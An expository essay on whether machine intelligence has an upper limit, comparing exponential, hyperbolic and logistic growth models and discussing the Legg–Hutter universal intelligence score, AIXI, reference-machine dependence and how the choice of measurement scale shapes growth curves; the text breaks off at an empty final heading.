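# Does intelligence have a ceiling? Exponential growth, S-curves and the missing theory of how intelligence scales

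## What it means for intelligence to keep growing, level off or hit a ceiling

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. People who forecast its arrival assume that machine intelligence can keep rising well past the human level. Their critics reply that growth in nature usually slows and stops, and that intelligence may do the same. Both sides use curves to argue their case, but they often misunderstand each other because they have different curves in mind.

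### Good's argument, and how high "super" is

The case for a steep rise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round of design would take, and most of the later dispute about ceilings is about those two quantities.

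The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, sets a higher bar by comparing the machine with groups rather than individuals. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts get only the technology of 2010, so that they can't match the machine by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. If the ceiling on intelligence lies above any single genius but below a large research field, superintelligence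 is possible in Bostrom's sense but not in the stricter one.

### Four growth equations

Four equations cover most of the curves in this debate. In each, A is the number used in a given model or study to represent a system's capability. t is time, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising at a given moment.

Exponential growth is the simplest:

dA/dt = kA

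In exponential growth, the speed of growth is proportional to the level already reached. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a bank balance at a fixed rate of interest. The level at time t is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level and k is the constant growth rate, so the doubling time never changes.

Raising A to a power r changes the picture a good deal, and the result depends on whether r is below or above 1:

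dA/dt = kA^r, with r < 1

dA/dt = kA^r, with r > 1

When r is below 1, progress still speeds up further progress, but less than proportionally, so the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit. With r = ½, for example, it ends up growing roughly as the square of time. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, t = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1)).

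In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives an example of the hyperbolic case, quoting a 1996 argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' subjective time. If the researchers are AI systems running on the computers they are improving, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In continuous form this is r = 2. As Chalmers himself says, no physical system can follow that equation to the end. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions typically reduce growth rates long before the curve would reach infinity, and it becomes an S-curve instead.

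The standard equation for such an S is the logistic one:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth speeds up until A reaches half of K, the curve's inflection point, then slows and approaches zero as A nears K. The solution is A(t) = K/(1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt)).

As an invented example, suppose A starts at 1 and k is set so that the exponential doubles every year. Two logistic curves have the same start and k, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other has a ceiling of 60.

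| Year | Exponential | Logistic, K = 1,000 | Logistic, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 31.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 48.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 56.7 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 59.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 60.0 |

At year 4 the exponential is about 1.5 per cent above the logistic curve with the high ceiling, but by year 10 it is twice as high.

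Suppose the best human scores 50 on this scale and, purely for the example, superintelligence starts at 500. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 500 at about year 10, one year later than the exponential. The curve with a ceiling of 60 passes the best human soon after year 8 and then gains almost nothing more. Exponential growth that stops after five years, say because the money ran out, ends at 32, below the best human. Whether growth reaches superintelligence therefore depends on how high the ceiling is and how long the growth lasts, not just on whether the curve is logistic or exponential.

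### Time, resources and the height of the ceiling

The table shows capability over time, but a curve of capability against resources such as computing power can have a different shape. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from rising investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down. If capability rose with the logarithm of effective compute, it would increase by the same amount each year. If it rose in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think both outcomes, and anything between them, are possible.

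As an intermediate case, suppose capability grows as effective compute to the power 0.3. Doubling the compute then raises capability by only 23 per cent, which most people would call sharply diminishing returns. But if compute rises tenfold a year, capability doubles every year, like the exponential in the table. A sceptic who points to diminishing returns to compute and an enthusiast who points to exponential progress over time may be describing the same system.

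Capability growth can also slow while the relation between compute and capability stays the same. Suppose investment stops growing while hardware and algorithms improve as before, so that effective compute rises only 4.5-fold a year. Under the same 0.3-power rule, capability then rises by 57 per cent a year instead of doubling. Anyone who saw only dates and scores could easily mistake this slowdown, caused by flat investment, for the approach of a ceiling.

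How high the ceiling is relative to human intelligence is a separate question. We can't answer it by fitting either curve unless the data extend far enough to show the ceiling, K.

Three terms distinguish these possibilities. In the *exponential regime*, proportional growth continues from present systems to well past the threshold of superintelligence, though not necessarily forever. In the *plateau regime*, growth stops because a method or an input runs out, and a new method or input could restart it. In the *bounded regime*, growth approaches a fixed ceiling that no method can pass. A logistic curve can describe a plateau or a bound equally well, because the equation doesn't specify whether K is the limit of one technique or of all possible techniques. Growth with r below 1 fits none of the three regimes. It eventually passes every level, but may take a long time. With r = ½, and the same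 start and k as in the table, A takes about 18 years to reach the best human and 62 to reach 500.

### Chalmers and Kelly on limits

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument so that opponents could say which step they reject. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The step from AI+ to AI++ requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

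The thesis could fail because of "limits in intelligence space", with people already at or near the top of what is possible. Chalmers grants that physics and the principles of computation may impose limits somewhere. But he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to them, and says it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper bound so recently. Human intelligence might also be at a local peak, where greater intelligence is possible but no series of gradual improvements leads to it. Chalmers answers that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and therefore many paths, and that designers can jump to a distant region that evolution would have had to reach gradually. These plausibility arguments make a bound exactly at the human level look like an odd coincidence, but they give no estimate of where the bound is.

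Chalmers takes diminishing returns more seriously. In his example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains continue for ever, but compounded they never exceed about 21 per cent. Growth therefore stalls just above the starting point, even though no barrier rules out higher intelligence. Chalmers responds that small differences in ability can have outsized effects, since Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. That is one anecdote about humans, and the returns when machines do the designing would have to be measured. He also concedes that the whole argument depends on how intelligence is measured and may fail if intelligence is rescaled logarithmically.

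In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer and *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly (2017) lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among five assumptions that he says have no evidence behind them. He argues that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason probably is too, and he asks why humans should not already be at the limit or just below it. Kelly is right that the claim of unlimited intelligence needs evidence, but his argument does not establish a low ceiling, because a finite quantity can have a limit far above present levels. Speed, one of his own examples, is limited by the speed of light, which is about 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter.

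Kelly's other objection seems to me-free readers of the debate the more interesting one.

Kelly also objects that intelligence is not a single dimension. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and he argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale. He adds that engineering involves trade-offs, so no single mind will do everything better than people do. If he is right, there is no single ceiling K to look for. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale, only better performance than humans in practically every field, and Chalmers restates his own argument in terms of particular capacities, such as programming, in which gains might lead to further gains.

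Kelly also asked Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting exponential progress, for evidence that AI grows exponentially. Kurzweil answered that exponential improvements in computing and algorithms add levels of ability one at a time, which Kelly took as nearly the opposite of an explosion. Kurzweil's answer describes how ability grows with resources, and it implies steady growth over time with no sign of a ceiling.

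### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has made the fullest case from growth curves that explosive trends level off. Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real process of exponential growth is part of a logistic curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) estimates how much growth is left once a trend starts to look explosive. A logistic curve differs from its matching exponential by 15 per cent when it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is about 7 times the level at that point. For American oil production, he places the "knee", the moment of apparent take-off, in the early 1930s, at 7 per cent of the eventual ceiling, which makes the ceiling about 14 times the level at the knee. World population and the number of transistors on a chip give multiples between 7 and 14. Modis concludes that trends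 of this kind have roughly one order of magnitude of growth left, too little for a runaway.

An exponential has no knee, as Modis points out, because the apparent bend moves with the scale of the graph. He therefore defines the knee by serious impact on society, and what counts as serious is a matter of judgement. A factor of 7 to 14 is also not obviously small, since a factor of ten separates the best human from superintelligence in the worked example above.

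The larger difficulty is that K, the ceiling, is hard to estimate from early data. Modis fits a logistic curve to world population since the time of Christ and reports a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way. The same passage puts the curve at 23 per cent of its ceiling, which would imply a ceiling of about 26 billion. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reports a ceiling of about 9 billion from data since 1950. The estimated ceiling therefore changes by a factor of about three or more depending on which period is fitted. Modis can reply that small S-curves stack up inside larger ones, as when Italian railways spread in three waves. On that view each wave ends in a plateau and only the outer envelope is a bound, but its height is just as hard to estimate from early data.

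To his credit, Modis also made dated forecasts. He took 28 turning points from the Big Bang to the Internet, assumed that all were equally important, and inferred how much change each brought from the time until the next. His logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033. His exponential fit put it in 2009, with four more by 2021 and infinite change soon after. Modis now counts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years before the logistic forecast. The exponential forecast did worse, since infinite change never came, but the logistic one also underestimated the pace. His newer fit, to a shorter list of human milestones, places AI near the peak, and Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the next comparable milestone around 2050–2052. These forecasts concern the complexity of societies, and they bear on machine intelligence only if the two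 rise and slow together, which Modis does not show.

### Who holds which view

Hardly anyone defends growth without any limit. According to Modis, even Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will become S-curves, but too late to make a practical difference. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, and expect diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute to determine how far machines get. They accept an ultimate bound, which they describe using AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can fully implement, and they allow that current methods may reach their own limits by the end of the decade. Chalmers, writing in 2010, also thought any bound was well above human intelligence, and that the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to build such systems, or active prevention. The philosopher David Thorstad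 emphasizes slowing growth. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his work, he argues that the easiest discoveries are already gone and that any component that resists improvement can hold back the rest. This argument supports a plateau or r below 1, but leaves open how high any final bound is. Modis expects world-changing innovation to slow from about now. Kelly comes closest to proposing a bound at the human level, though he raised it as a question and doubts that intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

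## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and the upper bounds they imply

None of these writers gives a figure for K, the ceiling on intelligence. Doing so would require a scale for measuring intelligence. Theoretical computer science offers one that assigns a number to every possible agent, with the highest number going to one ideal agent.

### The Legg–Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then express each part of that definition mathematically.

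In each round, an agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices this after some rounds and changes its guess.

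Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1. They considered discounting future rewards at a fixed rate instead. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step plans only about 20 steps ahead, and each choice of factor would give a different definition of intelligence.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58.

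Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ. (This K has nothing to do with the ceiling K of the logistic curve.) A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The score of an agent π is

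Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all the environments. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions led to rewards scores higher, and remembering more history or planning a step further ahead raises the score further. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than the agent with the table, because it can only play chess and the rules of chess take many bits to describe.

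Deep Blue's low rank points to a problem with using this scale to measure superintelligence. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10, and the total weight of all environments above n bits shrinks towards zero as n grows. A machine could therefore become vastly better at discovering new physics or running a large company, which presumably involve complex environments, and raise its score very little.

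The formula also doesn't account for how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level learning would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. Other definitions, such as François Chollet's, make efficiency central.

### AIXI, the agent at the top

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the score. AIXI treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about where it is, with a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation it updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

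An agent's score is its average reward over all environments, with simpler ones weighted more. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined as the agent that maximises this average. Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised program may still do better than AIXI in any particular environment.

Every agent, even AIXI, scores strictly between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives the full reward. Both environments have some weight in the score, so no agent can reach either 0 or 1.

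No computer can run AIXI. Finding K(μ) requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce a description of μ and which run for ever without doing so, and no general method can determine this. For some uncomputable quantities, a program can still print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that even this is impossible for AIXI's choices. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is hard to detect. Another is that the usual formula for future reward assumes that the interaction never ends. The guesses do settle with a different formula and an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

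Ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score in which later rewards count for less and less, so a program can get close by storing AIXI's first k moves in a table and taking any actions afterwards. The loss shrinks as k grows. But with ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 100 steps needs about 10^99 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nobody could compute the entries anyway. Some would also deny that a table is intelligent. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rival measure that gives a lookup table and an algorithm different values even when their outputs match.

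### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the real world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) considers whether a maximum score rules out an intelligence explosion. He begins with a world that contains only tic-tac-toe. Perfect play is easy to learn there, and players who reach this upper bound can differ in speed but not in skill.

A world of chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game. This search would take far too long in practice, so players can keep improving without reaching the bound. How much they improve with each increase in computing power is an empirical question, and Hutter's argument does not depend on the answer.

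Suppose a perfect chess program has intelligence I = 1, and the best program available at time t has intelligence t, for t below 1. Progress is steady and stops at 1. If we rate the same programs by 1/(1 − I) instead, a program at 0.9 gets 10, one at 0.99 gets 100 and one at 0.999 gets 1,000. The best program's rating goes to infinity as t approaches 1, so this scale has no ceiling, even though it ranks the programs in the same order.

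The rescaling has a striking effect on the logistic curve. If A follows that curve, with ceiling K, and I is the fraction A/K, then

1/(1 − I) = 1 + (A₀/(K − A₀))e^(kt)

This is an exponential plus a constant. In the earlier table, the curve with a ceiling of 60 barely moves after year 10, but on the new scale it soon starts doubling about once a year and never stops. A logistic fit to test scores therefore can't show that intelligence is levelling off unless there is a reason to prefer the original scale.

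Hutter does prefer it. A program at t + 0.001 seems to him only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t, so he doubts that the infinity on the second scale represents a real explosion. This intuition is about chess, however, and he grants that the real world is vastly richer, perhaps without limit. He also suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in score might decide who survives or holds power, as split seconds decide races, though he calls this analogy weak.

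No one knows where humans fall on the scale. Hutter considers whether people are already close to the top, in which case machines would be more intelligent than us but not incomprehensibly so. "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either," he writes. He sees no good reason why the progression in intelligence from worms to dogs to humans should end with us. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might score fairly low compared with some learning algorithms.

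### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer or language it is written for, so K(μ) depends on the choice of reference machine. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), which sets out an early version of the score, Legg and Hutter fix one universal machine. The usual justification is that any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program. If that program is c bits long, switching machines changes complexities by at most about c bits, however complicated the environment is.

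For prediction this is usually good enough, because a poor choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors. But the score weights environments by powers of 2, so a 100-bit translation can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. An agent that acts can also make a mistake it never discovers.

Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Their machine gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the penalty is not real. If the policy is bad enough, AIXI's score on an ordinary reference machine is close to the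 minimum.

The same trick works on the Legg–Hutter score itself. A reference machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment where an ordinary AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. Under this machine, that AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. Any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores near the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

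One of their examples is a legitimate reference machine on which no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999. A series of AI systems that improved steadily by any ordinary standard would appear on that scale as a flat line, perhaps with a single jump.

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged this problem in 2007 and suggested using only simple reference machines. They expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. To answer this, Markus Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

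Requiring short translation programs in both directions doesn't solve the problem either, because someone must still choose the machine to translate to and from. The requirement also wouldn't exclude every bad case. If the agent abandons its policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the full reward, the translation program in one direction takes 10 bits. The length of the other program depends largely on how complex the policy is, so it can also be short for a very simple policy such as doing nothing.

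More recent work narrows the problem without solving it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives a condition that any class of machines with desirable properties for induction must meet, and calls this a partial answer. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from sources that people care about, so that real-world data in effect determines the weights. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp instead changes the agent, by adding deliberate exploration to AIXI. Its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine, but it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

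Some critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the Legg–Hutter score as one of a family of measures, each with its own non-negative weights. If the total weight is finite and rewards are limited, every measure in the family has an upper bound. The objection about reference machines therefore doesn't remove the bound, but the weights determine which agents come close to it.

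### How complex a good predictor must be

AIXI is easy to define but impossible to run. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a program that does run could be both simple and very general. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s, each produced by some program. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data.

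No predictor learns every sequence, because for any predictor there is a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what it guesses. The program for this sequence only has to run the predictor and flip the answer, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would be one of those it is supposed to learn.

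Legg also described a predictor that nearly achieves this minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and predicts using one whose output matches the data so far. Most of the predictor's length encodes a single number, the count of those programs that never stop producing output.

A predictor with this kind of ability therefore needs roughly one bit of program for each bit of n. There is no ceiling, since for every n some program is able enough. The debate about superintelligence needs a law of this sort, but this one has little bearing on practical tasks. Legg proved that the sequences which need a complex predictor are all extraordinarily slow to compute. If some program produces the kth digit of a sequence within 2^k steps, for all large enough k, then one short, fixed predictor will eventually learn the sequence, however complex it is.

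That short predictor works by brute force. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. At n = 50 that is about 5 × 10^30 steps, or around 160,000 years on a computer performing 10^18 steps a second. For any process that runs at a practical speed, then, the obstacle is computing time, not the predictor's complexity. Legg adds that his argument also works for measures of complexity that include time or memory. This sets a minimum on the resources a general predictor needs, but it doesn't show how much ability a given amount of resources will produce.

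Legg's other main result is that any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state the problem is limited in what it can prove. Above some value of n, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns all sequences up to complexity n, even though infinitely many programs do.

If such a proof existed for some large n, a short program could search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that certifies a suitable predictor and print that predictor. The program would need only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. The predictor would then have a description far shorter than n bits, which Legg had already shown to be impossible. He puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 bits (125 bytes, or a line or two of text) for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

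Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same holds for agents that act, since they have to predict the rewards their actions will bring.

### Self-improvement and the recognition of superintelligence

Good's argument depends on each machine designing a better one. A machine might accept a new version of itself only after proving that it is better, the principle behind Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. If "better" means learning all sequences up to a higher complexity, Legg's theorem implies that the machine cannot prove this beyond about n = 1,000. It could still prove narrower claims, such as that new code gives the same answers in less time. A machine that tested its successors instead of requiring proof would not face this limit.

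The definition of complexity also limits programs that improve themselves without outside data or random numbers. Anyone could reconstruct the version reached after t rounds from the original program and the number t, so that version's complexity can exceed the original's by only about log₂ t bits plus a small overhead. For a million rounds, log₂ t is about 20. By Legg's theorem, such a program can never learn all sequences up to a complexity much greater than its original length.

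This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because real AI systems take in outside data, and computing time limits practical tasks far more than complexity does. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and Go and reached superhuman strength at both by playing against itself.

Hutter also considers an intelligence explosion through self-improvement implausible on fixed computing power, even with better algorithms. He may be right, but this is his judgement and he does not prove it.

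Rice's theorem, a standard result from 1953, bears on whether anyone could tell from a program's code that it was superintelligent. The theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's outputs and that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) discusses a 2021 paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues concluded on these grounds that intelligence is undecidable.

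Fox thinks they were mistaken, because intelligence also depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, he argues, people would have thought less of its intelligence, however good the answers were. Two programs with identical outputs could then differ in intelligence, so Rice's theorem would not apply. Fox claims only that whether intelligence is decidable remains unsettled until someone supplies a more complete definition.

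Legg and Hutter's definition ignores speed, so whether a program scores above 0.9, for example, depends only on its outputs. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it scores above 0.9, provided that some programs do and others do not. This does not limit how intelligent a machine can become, and particular cases may still be settled by proof or testing.

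### From computing power to a score

Forecasting machine intelligence from this theory would require a function that converts computing power into a score. One such function is F(L, T), the best Legg–Hutter score of any program that is at most L bits long and takes at most T steps to choose each action. F never falls as L or T grows, because every program allowed under the smaller limits is still allowed under the larger ones. It also can't exceed AIXI's score, so the bounded regime holds by definition on this scale.

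Even with an upper bound, F could rise along a smooth S-curve, in uneven steps or almost all at once. Nobody can calculate F exactly, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows which value of F corresponds to a human. F also describes the best program that exists within a given budget, whereas the pace of real progress depends on which programs developers find.

Genewein and colleagues come closest to describing how intelligence grows with computing power. They report that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. In the brute-force versions, however, steady gains in intelligence require computing power to grow very rapidly. Better algorithms exist, but no one has derived a rate of improvement that applies to today's AI systems. Genewein and colleagues also say that training a large model to predict internet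 text can be viewed as a limited approximation to the ideal predictor inside AIXI. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could go far beyond the human level, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

The alternative is to estimate the score by testing. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs to serve as environments, running the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on making the score practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a chosen weight and a result between 0 and 1. Such a score is easy to compute and has a known ceiling, the sum of the weights, but a system reaches that ceiling once it completes every task on the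 list, even if it could do more.

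## Why the shape of the curve depends on how intelligence is measured

Hutter's chess programs approached a ceiling on one scale and went to infinity on another, although both scales ranked them in the same order. The same can happen to any curve of intelligence against time or computing power. Such a curve needs a vertical axis that ranks minds and sets the size of the gaps between them. Researchers disagree about both the ranking and the gaps.

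### Is there one ranking of minds?

One option is to rank minds by how efficiently they learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. He argues that a system with enough built-in knowledge or practice can be highly skilled yet barely able to generalise. Suppose one program wins 90 per cent of its games after ten million practice games, and another wins 70 per cent after a hundred. The first program is more skilled, but the second is probably more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to this efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

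Chollet has since said that intelligence of this kind has a ceiling. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as calling it a conversion ratio "with an optimality bound" and comparing progress to making a ball rounder, which eventually brings only marginal gains. Towell agrees that intelligence is unlike height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. A bound on efficiency makes sense in simple cases. Finding one item among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 yes-or-no questions, so a learner that needs 40 has half the best possible efficiency. But even a perfectly efficient learner could gain more skill from more experience, and the remark does not show how close people are to the limit.

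Measuring either skill or efficiency requires combining results from many kinds of task into one number. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any way of doing this involves arbitrary choices. One set of weights might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, they write, while an equally plausible set gives a very different figure. Suppose system P scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in planning, and system Q scores 60 in both. On average, P leads 65 to 60 if the two skills count equally, but Q leads 60 to 57 if planning counts double.

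They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which splits AI ability into four parts, provides some evidence of this. By summer 2026, models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The number of parts is also disputed. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts one analysis that found three underlying factors in language models with another that found only one.

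The usual reply is that superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, accepts that intelligence is not one quantity, but points out that this is also true of animals, and humans still far outclass chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares intelligence with strength. Nobody can say whether Mike Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one may box better and the other lift more, but Tyson is clearly stronger than Alexander's grandmother. "Strength" is a useful word because different kinds of strength tend to be correlated, and Alexander reports that different kinds of intelligence are correlated about as closely. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance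 test, correlate at 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the grip strength of a person's two hands.

Those correlations come from humans, and AI systems may have quite different profiles of abilities. Still, a machine that meets Bostrom's definition ranks above people under almost any weighting of those abilities. The reply works less well for claims about growth because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, if minds can't be ranked in a single order, the vertical axis has no quantity that could grow exponentially.

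### What makes one gap twice another?

Even if everyone agreed on a ranking, it would only be an *ordinal* scale, which puts systems in order but doesn't measure the gaps between them. *Cardinal* scales also measure the gaps. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, a difference of one unit means the same everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Modis's rule that a ceiling lies 7 to 14 times above the "knee" requires a ratio scale, which exists for oil measured in barrels but may not exist for intelligence.

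Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability is even a true interval scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would say they are 50 per cent better.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses chess to show how much depends on the choice of scale. He explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Ignoring draws, a player rated d Elo points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. In an invented example, a program gains 100 Elo points a year and always plays the same opponent, whose strength stays constant.

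| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 4 | −400 | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but Elo rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at year 8. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in computer chess is better called linear or exponential. One reason to prefer the odds is that they have a true zero, but Lewis points out that the best engines now never lose to people, and few of us would call them infinitely better at chess.

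### Logarithms and infinities

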